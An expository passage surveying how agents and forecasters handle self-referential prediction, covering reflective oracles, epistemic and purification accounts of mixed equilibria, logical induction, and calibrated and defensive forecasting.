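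One can find part of an oracle by solving a game. The program that queries the oracle about whether it returns 1 with probability greater than 0.3, then does the opposite of the answer, corresponds to a game in which three players each choose 0 or 1. The first player gets 0.3 for choosing 0. For choosing 1, it gets 1 if the second player chooses 0 and nothing otherwise. The third player plays a variant of matching pennies against the second, with payoffs that force the second player to choose 1 with the same probability as the first. In equilibrium the first player must be indifferent between 0 and 1, so the second player chooses 0 with probability 0.3, and both choose 1 with probability 0.7. The same method works for any finite set of programs that query the oracle only about each other, if each program's number of queries is limited.

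Leike and colleagues extended the link to games with many steps. Agents with a reflective oracle can play an equilibrium in which each would still act optimally even after moves that none of them makes in that equilibrium.

### Players as ordinary parts of the world

Nash's proof starts with a list of players and assumes that each can randomize among its actions. Fallenstein and colleagues object that real-world players are physical things, no more fundamental than rocks or clouds. In their construction, an opponent is another piece of code inside the world program. The agent does not need a list of which parts of the world are players, and it evaluates its actions the same way whether the world contains an opponent or only a vending machine. An equilibrium results from each agent maximizing its own expected utility, without any instruction to play one.

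This closes a gap in earlier theories of ideal agents. AIXI, an agent proposed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, considers every environment that an ordinary program could produce. AIXI is not computable, so it cannot accurately model a game against another AIXI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Fallenstein and Taylor worked, announced a second paper addressing this problem. According to MIRI's *New papers on reflective oracles and agents*, a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle is itself a program of the kind it considers, so it can model agents as powerful as itself.

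A more powerful deterministic oracle would not be enough. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, explains why for predictors that average over a large class of possible data sources and give simpler ones more weight. If the oracle is deterministic, no program that uses it can compute the best such predictor's forecasts. A stronger oracle makes those forecasts computable, but it also enlarges the class of sources, and programs using the stronger oracle cannot compute the best predictor for the larger class. With a reflective oracle, the best predictor belongs to the class it predicts. This argument for randomness is stronger than matching pennies alone because it applies to deterministic oracles of any power.

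Fallenstein and colleagues also connect their result to a test discussed by the philosophers James Joyce and Allan Gibbard. An action passes if it still looks best to the agent after the agent learns that it will take that action. In matching pennies against an accurate predictor, choosing heads fails the test. Matcher's choice of heads is evidence that Mismatcher has predicted heads and will play tails, so Matcher would rather have chosen tails. Choosing tails fails for the same reason, but tossing a coin passes.

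### Can a computer approximate the oracle?

No computer can be a reflective oracle. Suppose a program could calculate, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to any query. Then another program could apply this method to the query about whether it returns 1 with probability above 0.5, and return 0 if the result was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Its output would be certain, so the oracle would have to answer 0 or 1 with certainty. An accuracy of 1/3 is enough to tell those two cases apart, so the program would always do the opposite of what the oracle answered, which is a contradiction. Programs that can only sample the oracle's answers cannot produce this contradiction. Leike and colleagues use a similar argument to show that a reflective oracle cannot serve as a halting oracle, because its random answers leave out too much information.

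They also showed, however, that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means that an ordinary program can produce, for each of the oracle's probabilities, an endless series of estimates that converges to the right value. The user can stop the program at any time and take its latest estimate, which will be close if the program has run for long enough, but the user can't tell how long is enough.

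The program puts all possible queries in order. At stage k, it assigns each of the first k queries a probability that is a multiple of 1/2ᵏ. It runs the programs in those queries for k steps each and rejects the assignment if the results already break one of the oracle's conditions. Otherwise, it moves on to a finer assignment that covers one more query, and it backtracks if every such assignment is rejected. Each stage has finitely many assignments, so the program can return to it only finitely many times. Its estimates therefore converge to a reflective oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) extends this result from two possible outputs to any finite number and notes that other reflective oracles are not limit-computable.

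Limit computability is a weak guarantee. Even the halting problem is limit computable, because one program can answer that another never stops, and change its answer if the other stops. An agent that has to act by a deadline cannot know whether its current estimate is accurate. The reply is better for a small game with a known table of payoffs, which an ordinary algorithm can solve without an endless search.

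Meulemans and colleagues raise a different problem, with programs that may run forever. Suppose a program returns 1 with probability 0.2, returns 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise never stops. A reflective oracle may treat its probability of returning 1 as any number from 0.2 to 0.5, so the forecasts of a predictor that averages over all programs depend on these arbitrary choices. Their alternative oracle answers queries only about the forecasts of one such predictor, and it adds no probability for programs that never stop. But each program has to limit its oracle queries for the next bit of output before it makes any of them, which rules out some exact planning. This oracle also answers at random only when the probability equals the threshold. The problem doesn't affect the agents in the game construction, since they always stop.

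### Why an indifferent agent would randomize

A standard objection to mixed strategies is that an indifferent agent has no reason to choose the equilibrium odds. Using the oracle answers this objection because the agent never decides to randomize. It asks the oracle which action is better, and when the actions tie, the oracle makes the random choice.

No program that uses a reflective oracle can follow a simple rule for ties, such as "if heads is at least as good as tails, play heads", in every situation. If Matcher could, it would always play a definite action in matching pennies, and no odds for the two players would be consistent. That contradicts the fact that a reflective oracle provides consistent odds for every program that uses it. In practice, the agent cannot follow the rule because it cannot confirm that two actions have exactly equal value, although it can estimate each value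 as closely as it likes. Leike and colleagues note that a deterministic optimal strategy always exists, but that an agent with a reflective oracle typically cannot compute one.

If a designer wrote Matcher to ignore the oracle and always play heads, Matcher would always lose. Mismatcher's query is about the program it actually faces, so the oracle would answer "tails" every time. Matcher would do no worse by always playing heads if Mismatcher kept choosing at random, but Mismatcher's choice depends on the oracle's answer. The designer therefore has a good reason to build an agent that randomizes, even though the agent has no motive to do so at the moment of choice.

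### One oracle for all agents

The construction assumes that every agent uses the same oracle, which is harder to defend. Suppose one player in the coordination game has an oracle that makes both agents play heads, and the other has an oracle that makes both play tails. Each oracle is correct about programs that use it, but the first player will choose heads, the second tails, and both will get nothing. The oracles would have to answer questions about each other to prevent this, which brings back the original problem. Wyeth and colleagues met this difficulty with players who have different sets of actions and solved it with a single oracle that handles all the sets.

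They call the shared oracle a critical assumption and find it hard to justify. It is reasonable when an agent predicts itself. More speculatively, they suggest that it might also suit members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind. Two strangers playing matching pennies are not much like any of these cases. The theorem shows that consistent mutual prediction is possible for them, but not how they would come to share the same predictions.

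The construction also needs the oracle's answers to be independent of one another. Matcher's action is the oracle's answer to Matcher's query. If the oracle gave the same answer whenever a program repeated a query, Mismatcher could send it Matcher's query, learn Matcher's action, and play the opposite. With independent answers, Mismatcher learns only the odds. Kusum keeps this requirement and specifies that each oracle call uses fresh randomness. The oracle thus gives every agent private randomness, meaning random draws that the other agents cannot see. A computer approximation of the oracle would produce only the odds, so each agent would still need its own random draws that its opponents could neither observe nor reproduce.

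## The view that uncertain beliefs are enough

Agents that share a reflective oracle act at random in matching pennies, but many game theorists think players don't have to. On their view, each player picks heads or tails, and "heads with probability one half" describes what the other player believes about that choice.

In many games, it is odd to expect players to randomize deliberately. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015), John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern defended randomizing as a way to hide a choice from an opponent, which makes sense in matching pennies. But mixed equilibria also exist in coordination games, where players would do better to reveal their choices. The belief reading, which grew out of work by John Harsanyi and Robert Aumann in the 1970s, avoids this problem because it does not require anyone to randomize.

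### What the players have to know

The standard statement of the view is Aumann and Brandenburger's *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995). They call a player's probabilities for the other players' actions a conjecture, and they say a player "knows" something if the player gives it probability 1. In their model, each player chooses a definite action and knows what it is.

Aumann and Brandenburger prove that two players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium if each player knows both players' payoffs, knows that the other is rational (maximizes expected payoff given its beliefs), and knows the other's conjecture.

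In matching pennies, if the players know each other's beliefs and know that they are both rational, each must think the other equally likely to play heads or tails. Neither can be certain of the other's action. If Mismatcher were certain that Matcher would play heads, Matcher would know this, expect Mismatcher to play tails, and play tails, and Mismatcher could work that out. So Mismatcher must think that Matcher might play either. Both actions must then be best responses to Matcher's belief about Mismatcher, which is true only if Matcher gives heads and tails equal probability. Matcher therefore also thinks that Mismatcher might play either, so by the same argument Mismatcher's belief must be half and half.

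The proof does not need common knowledge, in which everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on forever. Game theorists had often written as if equilibrium depended on common knowledge, and Aumann and Brandenburger admit that they had too.

With three or more players, it takes stronger conditions to guarantee that beliefs form an equilibrium. Two players may disagree about the third, in which case no single mixed strategy describes what they both believe. Even agreement about each player separately is not enough. In one of Aumann and Brandenburger's examples, a third player, Matt, can bet on whether two people playing matching pennies will make the same choice. He gets 3 if he bets on a match and is right, nothing if he is wrong, and 2 if he does not bet. Everyone thinks that each penny is equally likely to show heads or tails. If the two choices are independent,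 betting is worth only 1.5, so Matt does not bet in the game's only equilibrium. But Matt may believe that the choices are correlated and will match three times out of four. Betting is then worth 2.25, so he bets, and the others correctly expect him to. All three are rational and agree about each player separately, but their beliefs do not form an equilibrium.

The theorem for three or more players excludes such cases by adding two conditions. The players must have a common prior, meaning their beliefs differ only because they have received different information, and their conjectures must be common knowledge. Aumann and Brandenburger construct a version of Matt's bet for each condition to show that the theorem fails without it.

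Aumann and Brandenburger illustrate how one player could know another's conjecture with the example of a car buyer who knows what statistics the salesman has about how customers bargain, and therefore knows what he expects of her. They say they do not want to make too much of this example. It works for members of a large, well-studied population but is less convincing for two unusual programs that have never met.

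### Small private preferences

Knowing that beliefs are in equilibrium does not explain why they should be half and half when each player makes a definite choice. Harsanyi's 1973 explanation is that a table of payoffs leaves out a player's small preferences, such as a slight liking for heads, which the other players cannot see.

Suppose each player in matching pennies gets a private bonus for playing heads. The bonus can be any amount from −10 to +10 cents, all equally likely, and the two bonuses are independent. If Matcher expects Mismatcher to play heads with probability 1/2, heads and tails are equally good apart from the bonus. Matcher therefore plays heads if its bonus is positive and tails if it is negative. Mismatcher does the same. Each player has a single best action, since a bonus of exactly zero has probability zero, and each correctly believes that the other will play heads with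 probability 1/2.

No other prediction is consistent. If Matcher expected Mismatcher to play heads with probability 0.51, heads would be worth 2 cents more to Matcher than tails before the bonus. Matcher would play heads whenever its bonus was above −2 cents, which happens 60 percent of the time. Against a 60 percent chance of heads, tails is worth 20 cents more to Mismatcher, more than any bonus can offset. Mismatcher would always play tails, so Matcher's prediction of 0.51 would be wrong.

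The bonuses do not have to be symmetrical. If both run from 0 to 10 cents, so that everyone likes heads at least a little, the consistent probabilities of heads are about 52.6 percent for Matcher and 47.6 percent for Mismatcher. If they run from 0 to 1 cent, the probabilities are about 50.2 and 49.8 percent, and they approach 50 percent as the bonuses shrink further. Harsanyi proved that in almost all finite games, adding small private payoffs produces nearby equilibria in which nobody randomizes. Economists call this purification.

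Purification also produces uneven odds. In the asymmetric game with a base prize of $10 and a large prize of $80, Column has to play Left with probability 1/8. Suppose Row gets a private bonus for playing Top and Column gets one for playing Left, each between −10 and +10 cents. In equilibrium, Row plays Top about 50.4 percent of the time, which makes Left worth 7.5 cents less to Column than Right before the bonus. Column therefore plays Left only when its bonus exceeds 7.5 cents, which happens one time in eight.

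The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics (2008) describes the conditions for Harsanyi's result as strong. The private payoffs must vary continuously and be independent across players. If they are correlated, the result can fail, because a player's private information then reveals something about the other's. In 1982 Roy Radner and Robert Rosenthal constructed a version of matching pennies with correlated private signals that has no equilibrium in pure strategies. *Approximate Purification of Mixed Strategies* (1983) gives a weaker result under weaker conditions. It shows that a player can often replace a mixed strategy with a pure one that changes nobody's expected payoff by much, whatever the other players do.

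Purification is less reliable in games with many rounds. *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma, Second Version* examines mixed equilibria in which players remember only the previous round. If players still remember only one round after private payoffs are added, then for almost any distribution of those payoffs, no equilibrium of the new game comes close to the original ones. *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Bhaskar and Stinchcombe, 2024) uses private payoffs, attached to every possible ending of a game with several moves, to decide which of its equilibria are reasonable.

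### Uncertainty about one's own action

Aumann and Brandenburger's players are uncertain only about each other, but some philosophers also apply the belief reading to an agent's uncertainty about itself. Their usual example is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper brought into decision theory in 1978. A man must spend tomorrow in Damascus, where he is now, or in Aleppo. Death has already predicted which city he will choose and will be waiting there. The man knows that Death's predictions are always right.

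Suppose he values survival at 100 and death at 0, and the journey to Aleppo subtracts 10. Let q be his probability that he will go to Aleppo. Since he trusts the prediction, q is also his probability that Death is in Aleppo. A causal decision theorist treats Death's location as unaffected by his choice, so the expected value of going to Aleppo is 100(1 − q) − 10, and that of Damascus is 100q.

| Probability that he will go to Aleppo | Value of Aleppo | Value of Damascus |
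|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 0 |
| 22.5% | 67.5 | 22.5 |
| 33.75% | 56.25 | 33.75 |
| 45% | 45 | 45 |
| 100% | −10 | 100 |

If he is certain that he will stay, or certain that he will leave, he should do the opposite. But he could change his mind gradually, raising q by a quarter of a percentage point for each point by which Aleppo looks better. Starting from 0, q would rise to 22.5 percent, then 33.75, then about 39.4, approaching 45, where the two cities are equally good and he has no reason to change q further. If he reacted four times as strongly, q would alternate between 0 and 90 percent forever.

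The philosopher Brian Skyrms developed this account of deliberation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats a player's mixed strategy as the player's own uncertainty about what it will do when it finishes deliberating.

Fallenstein and colleagues took from Joyce and Gibbard the test that an action should still look best once the agent learns it will take it. The test goes back to Richard Jeffrey, who called an action that passes "ratifiable". Neither city is ratifiable here, as the first and last rows of the table show. Joyce answers that the man should evaluate his options from the balance point, where they tie, and that he may then pick either one. The man's state of belief is stable at that point, but only until he knows which city he has picked.

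This seems to me the weakest part of the view, because the man's estimate of his prospects at the balance point is badly misleading. He values each city at 45, but Death is always right, so he will get −10 if he goes to Aleppo and 0 if he stays. His probability of 45 percent may be reasonable for his own location and for Death's, taken separately, but the two locations always coincide. If he tossed a fair coin that Death could not predict, he would survive half the time, and his average result would be 45. Causal decision theorists can reply that Death is already in one city or the other, and nothing the man does now can change that. This is true, but he could have had an even chance of survival by bringing such a coin.

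### A sentence about its own price

A cleaner case comes from mathematics, where the uncertainty is about a fact that calculation could settle. Let G be the sentence "the probability of G is below 0.8". G is true if the system gives it a probability below 0.8, and false otherwise.

In 2013 Paul Christiano and three colleagues showed in *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic* that a formal system can assign probabilities to sentences about their own probabilities without contradiction. They required that whenever a sentence's probability lies strictly between two bounds, the system assigns probability 1 to the claim that it lies between them. The system need not assign probability 1 to any exact value. One such sentence, G, is true exactly when its own probability is below 0.8. If G's probability were below 0.8, the system would assign probability 1 to that fact, and therefore to G.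 If it were above 0.8, G would have probability 0. Both cases are contradictory, so the probability must be exactly 0.8. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem shows that some assignment meets the requirement for every sentence at once, but the proof gives no way to compute it.

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) later gave a computable method. Its algorithm treats the probability of a mathematical statement as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The algorithm simulates traders who look for mistakes in the prices and sets each day's prices so that no efficient trading strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount.

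The traders see the day's prices before they trade, but the prices depend on their trades. The algorithm therefore looks for a fixed point of a map from prices to prices. The map adds to each price the net number of shares that the traders would buy at those prices (a sale counts as negative) and keeps the result between 0 and 1. At a fixed point, the traders buy only at $1 and sell only at $0, so they cannot profit. Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point if the trades change continuously with the prices.

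A single trader who bought one share of G below 80 cents and sold one otherwise would recreate the threshold response, which has no fixed point. If the trader instead buys less and less as the price approaches 80 cents, and gradually starts selling above it, 80 cents is a fixed point. The algorithm uses brute-force search to find an approximate fixed point, accurate enough that the traders' combined gain is at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n and less than a dollar over all days.

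Garrabrant and colleagues consider a series of such sentences, in which the sentence for day n says that its own price on that day will be below p. They prove that this price tends to p as n grows. On any given day the price is slightly below or slightly above p, so the sentence is either true or false, but the traders cannot tell which. With p at 80 cents, they would buy if the sentence looked more than 80 percent likely to be true and sell if it looked less likely than that.

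They compare this to a case where a friend with a precise brain scanner asks how likely you think this claim is: "At ten tomorrow morning, your confidence in this claim will be below 80 percent." As you grow more confident, the claim looks false, and as you grow more doubtful, it looks true. Your confidence therefore ends up so close to 80 percent that you cannot guess what the scanner will show.

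The algorithm is deterministic, so it is an example of hedged belief without randomization. It is limited as a model of agents because its guarantees hold only in the long run, it is far too slow to use, and it does not choose actions. Someone with enough computing power to calculate the day's price precisely would also know whether the sentence was true.

### What an indifferent agent should do

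If Matcher believes heads and tails are equally likely, both choices are equally good, so the belief doesn't determine which one Matcher will make. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that Aumann and Brandenburger's result is about beliefs and does not imply that the players' actions form an equilibrium. Its example is a coordination game in which Ann and Bob each get 2 if they choose up and left, 1 if they choose down and right, and nothing otherwise. If Ann thinks Bob will choose left with probability 1/3, both of her actions have an expected payoff of 2/3. The same is true of Bob's actions if he thinks Ann will choose up with probability 1/3. Ann may then choose up while Bob chooses right, in which case both get nothing even though they meet every condition of the theorem.

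Aumann and Brandenburger reply that their model is a language for describing what players do and believe, and isn't meant to advise them. That is reasonable for a theorist studying a game, but whoever writes Matcher's code has to make it choose heads or tails. If the code always breaks ties by choosing heads and Mismatcher knows this, Mismatcher no longer has a reason to hedge.

Harsanyi's account does better here, because a player with a private bonus is almost never indifferent and can follow its preference. A program may have no such preferences, though. Its designer could add a small bonus, but a fixed bonus would lead to the same choice every time, and an opponent could learn that choice over repeated play. A bonus that changed unpredictably from game to game would avoid this, but it would randomize the program's choice just as a coin flip would.

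### Opponents who can see the private information

Purification depends on the opponent not knowing a player's exact payoffs. Suppose Mismatcher can read Matcher's payoffs and sees a bonus of 3 cents for heads. It expects heads and plays tails. If Matcher can foresee this, it switches to tails, giving up the 3 cents to win the dollar, and the cycle of best responses starts again. Fallenstein and colleagues consider a case in which both players know the exact state of the world when they start deliberating, which would include any bonuses.

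Defenders can answer that the private information could come from outside the code, for example from a sensor reading that arrives after the opponent has read the program, and that it need not affect payoffs. Greinecker and Podczeck (2013), in *Purification and Independence*, prove several purification results by placing a randomizing device inside each player's private information. The player's action is then a deterministic function of what it observes. This makes the proofs short, but it also supports the critics, because the agent still needs private randomness, now in what it observes rather than in how it chooses.

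A second reply relies on limits to calculation. Suppose Matcher's public code plays heads if some very late digit of pi is even. This rule is neither random nor secret, but if no shortcut for predicting such digits exists, a logical inductor that cannot yet calculate the digit will give heads a probability of about one half. This protects Matcher from an opponent with too little time to do the calculation, but not from an equal, because Matcher has to calculate the digit to play, and Mismatcher can do the same calculation in the same time.

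## The view that the forecast itself should be hedged

A third approach is to hedge the forecasts themselves. This makes them match the outcomes in the long run, which is the only requirement, even if the agents are trying to prove the forecaster wrong. The approach assumes nothing about the agents, whereas a reflective oracle answers questions about their programs, and Aumann and Brandenburger's players know each other's payoffs and beliefs.

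### Calibration

A forecaster is calibrated if the events it forecasts with probability x happen about a fraction x of the time. For example, about 30 percent of the days with a forecast of a 30 percent chance of rain should be rainy. The calibration score measures how far a forecaster falls short of this. It is the average, over all days, of the gap between the day's forecast and the actual frequency of rain on days with that forecast. Suppose a forecaster said 30 percent on 60 days, 24 of them rainy, and 80 percent on 40 days, 32 of them rainy. The gap is 0.10 for the first 60 days and zero for the other 40, so the score is 0.06.

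Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, explain the value of calibration with the example of a traveler in an unfamiliar city. If the local forecasts are calibrated, the traveler can act on a "70 percent" chance of rain without studying the forecaster's record. The same forecasts serve a timid traveler, who can carry an umbrella whenever the chance is above 20 percent, and a hardy one, who can carry one only when it is above 99 percent.

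Calibration is a weak requirement. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always gives a 50 percent chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, although anyone who noticed the pattern could do much better.

### Why every deterministic forecaster fails

A deterministic forecaster follows a rule that turns the record so far into a single forecast for the next day. The statistician Philip Dawid found that for any such rule, there is a sequence of outcomes that defeats it. *Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2018) describes this as the sequence in which the event happens exactly when the forecast is below one half.

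The event then happens on every day with a forecast below one half and on no other day, so forecasts below one half are too low by more than 0.5 and the rest are too high by at least 0.5. The calibration score therefore never falls below 0.5, whatever the rule. An agent who knows the rule and the record can calculate the forecast, so nobody has to reveal it. Each day, the agent is using the threshold response, which has no fixed point.

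Oakes (1985) showed in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that the outcomes need not be so extreme. In his example, the probability of rain depends on the forecast but never equals it. A forecast of 20 percent leads to a 70 percent chance of rain, and a forecast of 80 percent leads to a 20 percent chance. Over many days with a forecast of 20 percent, the frequency of rain approaches 70 percent.

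In 1982 Dawid studied a Bayesian forecaster, who starts with a belief about the probability of every possible sequence of outcomes and updates it as the outcomes arrive. He proved that such a forecaster always gives probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. Dawid thought it doubtful, though possible, that some set of starting probabilities would be calibrated on every sequence. Oakes's example, given in reply, shows that none is. This is a serious problem for the view that uncertain beliefs are enough, because an agent can hold a coherent, hedged belief and be certain that it is calibrated, while an opponent who can work out the belief makes it wrong every day.

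### What randomizing adds

In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) treat forecasting as a game against nature. A forecaster that cannot randomize loses, but one that randomizes can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the actual frequencies, on any sequence of outcomes.

The agent who controls the outcomes may know the forecaster's method, the whole record and the odds of each forecast being drawn today. But *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) states that the agent must choose the outcome before seeing which forecast is drawn.

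A proof by Hart shows why randomizing works. Suppose the forecaster knew the probability that the agent would bring about today's event. It could announce that probability, rounded to the nearest value on a grid, and its forecasts would be calibrated apart from rounding and luck. By John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem, a player in a finite zero-sum game can secure the same expected payoff without knowing the opponent's mixed strategy as it could if told that strategy, provided it uses a suitable mixed strategy of its own. So some randomized rule does as well as the forecaster who knew the probability. However, the proof treats the whole series of forecasts as one enormous game, so it gives no practical way to find the rule.

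Calibration of this kind takes many forecasts. Foster and Vohra's method keeps the total error over T forecasts to the order of T^(2/3), so cutting the average error tenfold takes about a thousand times as many forecasts. No one improved the exponent for more than two decades, until Dagan and colleagues proved in 2025 that it could be lowered, without saying by how much. Dai and Fishelson gave the first explicit figure, about 0.663, which reduces the thousandfold increase to about 930-fold. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, cite a proof that no method can get the exponent below about 0.544, so even the best possible forecaster would need more than 150 times as many forecasts to cut the average error tenfold.

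### Hedging against past errors

For yes-or-no events, Foster and Hart found a rule simple enough to use by hand. The forecaster picks from a grid of values, such as 0, 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 1. For each value, it records the past error, which is the fraction of times the event happened after that forecast, minus the forecast.

Suppose the past error is +0.10 at 0.6 and −0.05 at 0.7. The event has followed 70 percent of the forecasts of 0.6 and 65 percent of the forecasts of 0.7. If the forecaster announces 0.6 again and the event happens, the error at 0.6 will tend to grow. If it announces 0.7 and the event does not happen, the error at 0.7 will tend to grow. The rule is to announce 0.6 with probability 1/3 and 0.7 with probability 2/3. These probabilities are inversely proportional to the sizes of the two errors, so the past error at the announced value is zero on average:

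(1/3)(0.10) + (2/3)(−0.05) = 0.

Today's error is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. It adds to the past error at the announced value if the product of the two errors is positive, and offsets it if the product is negative.

| Forecast announced | If the event happens | If it does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 × 0.4 = +0.040 | 0.10 × (−0.6) = −0.060 |
| 0.7 | −0.05 × 0.3 = −0.015 | −0.05 × (−0.7) = +0.035 |
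| Average with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3 | +0.0033 | +0.0033 |

The average is the same in both columns, so an agent who cannot see the draw cannot affect the average. The remaining 0.0033 exists only because the two forecasts are 0.1 apart, and a finer grid would make it smaller.

The forecaster can always find a suitable value or pair of values. An event cannot happen less than 0 percent or more than 100 percent of the time, so the past error is never negative at a forecast of 0 and never positive at a forecast of 1. Going up the grid, either some value has an error of exactly zero, and the forecaster announces it, or the error changes from positive to negative between two neighbors.

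Calibration can be shown by tracking the sum, over all grid values, of the squared past error at each value times the number of times the forecaster has used it. Each day this sum changes by twice the product in the table, minus the square of the past error at the announced value, plus a term that shrinks as the record gets longer. In the example, the first two terms give an expected change of 0.0067 − 0.0050, or about 0.0017. Foster and Hart's argument implies that on this grid the expected change from these two terms is never more than 0.0025. In the long run, the average squared error per day is therefore at most 0.0025, and the calibration score is at most 0.05, half the grid spacing. No rule restricted to this grid can guarantee a better score, because if an event happens with probability 5 percent each day, the nearest forecasts, 0 and 0.1, are both wrong by 0.05.

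Foster and Hart suggest that "backcasting" would be a better name for this than forecasting, because the rule only corrects the past record and doesn't estimate what is likely to happen next. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) gives an extreme example, in which the forecaster only has to match the overall frequency of an event. It can do so by forecasting each day, with certainty, whatever happened the day before. After T days, its average forecast differs from the actual frequency by at most 1/T, for any sequence of outcomes. If it rains every other day, this forecaster is wrong every time after the first day and still passes. The value of a forecaster's success therefore depends on which tests it has to pass.

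### Pooling nearby forecasts

The usual calibration score treats forecasts of 29.99 and 30.01 percent as unrelated. Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, imagine that it rains on 10 of the 200 days with a forecast of 30.01 percent and on 80 of the 100 days with a forecast of 29.99 percent. The forecaster scores very badly, even though the forecast was about 30 percent on all 300 days and it rained on 90 of them, exactly 30 percent.

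Ji and Gu give another example of the same oddity. A forecaster who always says 1/2 has a score of zero if half the days are rainy. If the forecaster changes each forecast by a different tiny amount, no two days share a forecast, so each forecast is compared with a single outcome and the score rises to about 0.5.

Continuous calibration removes these jumps by pooling nearby forecasts. Each day's forecast counts partly toward several neighboring groups, in shares that change continuously with the forecast. A forecaster is continuously calibrated if the average error in every group, weighted by how much the forecaster uses the group, goes to zero. Foster and Hart proved that a deterministic forecaster can guarantee this whatever the agents do.

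Such a forecaster can stay nearly calibrated even against the agent who produces the event exactly when the forecast is below one half. For example, it could forecast 50.01 percent on odd days and 49.99 percent on even days. The event then happens only on even days, so it happens half the time, and every forecast is close to one half. In Garrabrant and colleagues' logical induction, the price of a sentence about its own price behaves in much the same way, falling just above or just below the critical value.

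The forecaster chooses its next forecast using the pooled past error around each possible value p, which varies continuously with p. If this error is positive or zero at p = 1, it forecasts 1. If the error is negative or zero at p = 0, it forecasts 0. Otherwise the error must cross zero somewhere in between, and the forecaster finds that point by repeatedly halving the range and uses it as the forecast. In the earlier example, suppose that the forecaster has used 0.6 and 0.7 equally often and that the pooled error falls in a straight line from +0.10 to −0.05 between them. The error crosses zero at 0.667, so that is the deterministic forecast. It equals the average of the randomized forecast, since (1/3)(0.6) + (2/3)(0.7) = 0.667.

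Vovk and colleagues describe the same method as a game against a skeptic who bets on the event at the forecaster's odds. The skeptic first says how much it would bet at each possible forecast, with negative amounts for bets against the event, and these amounts must vary continuously. The forecaster then picks a forecast at which the skeptic would bet nothing. If the skeptic would bet on the event at every forecast, the forecaster says 1, and the skeptic cannot win. The skeptic's capital therefore never grows. In a small experiment, Vovk and colleagues ran one such forecaster on 1,000 random bits, followed by 1,000 zeros and then 1,000 ones. On the random bits, its forecasts nearly matched those of a standard method based on the frequency so far. Its forecasts fell fairly quickly when the zeros began. When the ones began, they rose again but paused near one half, which would have been the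 right forecast if the random bits had returned.

When a forecast consists of several numbers, such as all players' mixed strategies in a game, halving a range no longer works, so Foster and Hart use Brouwer's theorem instead. Their map shifts each possible forecast in the direction of the pooled past error around it. If the result falls outside the set of possible forecasts, the map moves it to the nearest point in the set. The map is continuous because the pooled errors are, so it has a fixed point. At that point, the pooled past error either is zero or points straight out of the set. No outcome lies in that direction, so today's error cannot add to the past one.

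The proofs of the 1954 theorems and Nash's proof use fixed-point theorems on the agents' responses, so those responses had to be continuous or have their jumps filled in. Foster and Hart apply Brouwer's theorem to the forecaster's own past errors, so only the scoring method has to be continuous, and the agents' responses to forecasts can have any jumps.

Pooling also makes calibration faster. Ji and Gu cite a deterministic rule whose T forecasts can always be made perfectly calibrated by changing them by a total of at most 2√T + 1. After 10,000 forecasts this is at most 201, or about 0.02 per forecast. They also prove that no forecaster can do better than the order of √T, even by randomizing. Their proof uses an adversary that makes the event more likely whenever it has happened more often than forecast. The forecaster can then cancel the accumulated error only by forecasting too high when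 its forecasts are already above one half, and a continuous test can detect that pattern. Fair coin tosses would not be enough for the proof, because a forecaster could cancel the error by adjusting its forecasts slightly.

### Forecasts revealed in advance

Foster and Hart call forecasts "leaky" if the agent can see them before acting. Election polls, economic forecasts and published predictions about an AI agent's behavior are leaky.

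A deterministic forecaster is no worse off if its forecasts are leaky, meaning that the agent sees each one before acting. The agent could already have calculated the forecast from the rule and the record, and the proof of continuous calibration covers every possible outcome after each forecast, including outcomes the agent chose in response.

A randomized forecaster loses its guarantee if the agent sees the announcement before acting, because the forecaster's errors cancel only on average over a draw that the agent cannot see. The agent in the example would make the event happen after seeing 0.6, which gives a product of +0.040, and prevent it after seeing 0.7, which gives +0.035. The average is then (1/3)(0.040) + (2/3)(0.035), or about 0.037, eleven times as large as before.

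The randomized forecaster must therefore keep the result of its draw private, at least until the agents have acted. It can safely reveal the odds of the draw, because the proof holds even if the agents know them.

A randomized forecast is sometimes safe to reveal. If the forecaster randomizes only between two very close values, such as 29.99 and 30.01 percent, an agent who sees the draw can ruin the ordinary calibration score, but Foster and Hart point out that the forecasts stay calibrated once nearby values are pooled. No method, randomized or deterministic, can guarantee a good ordinary score when the agent sees the forecast first.

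Leaky forecasts also offer a way to find a consistent prediction. Suppose the agents always respond to a forecast of p by producing the value R(p), and R is continuous. Outcomes after forecasts near p are then close to R(p), so a continuously calibrated forecaster must choose forecasts with R(p) close to p nearly all the time. The forecaster does not need to know R. Palacio-Vera thought that needing to know it was the weak point of Grunberg and Modigliani's proposal. But Foster and Hart note that when each forecast consists of many numbers, the required fixed points can be as hard to compute as Nash equilibria, whereas the minimax problems behind the randomized rules can be solved quickly.

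### From a series of forecasts to one predictor

The methods described so far produce a new forecasting rule after every outcome, but a school or hospital usually wants one predictor that it can apply to everyone. Perdomo shows how to turn any deterministic online method into such a predictor, even if its forecasts affect the outcomes.

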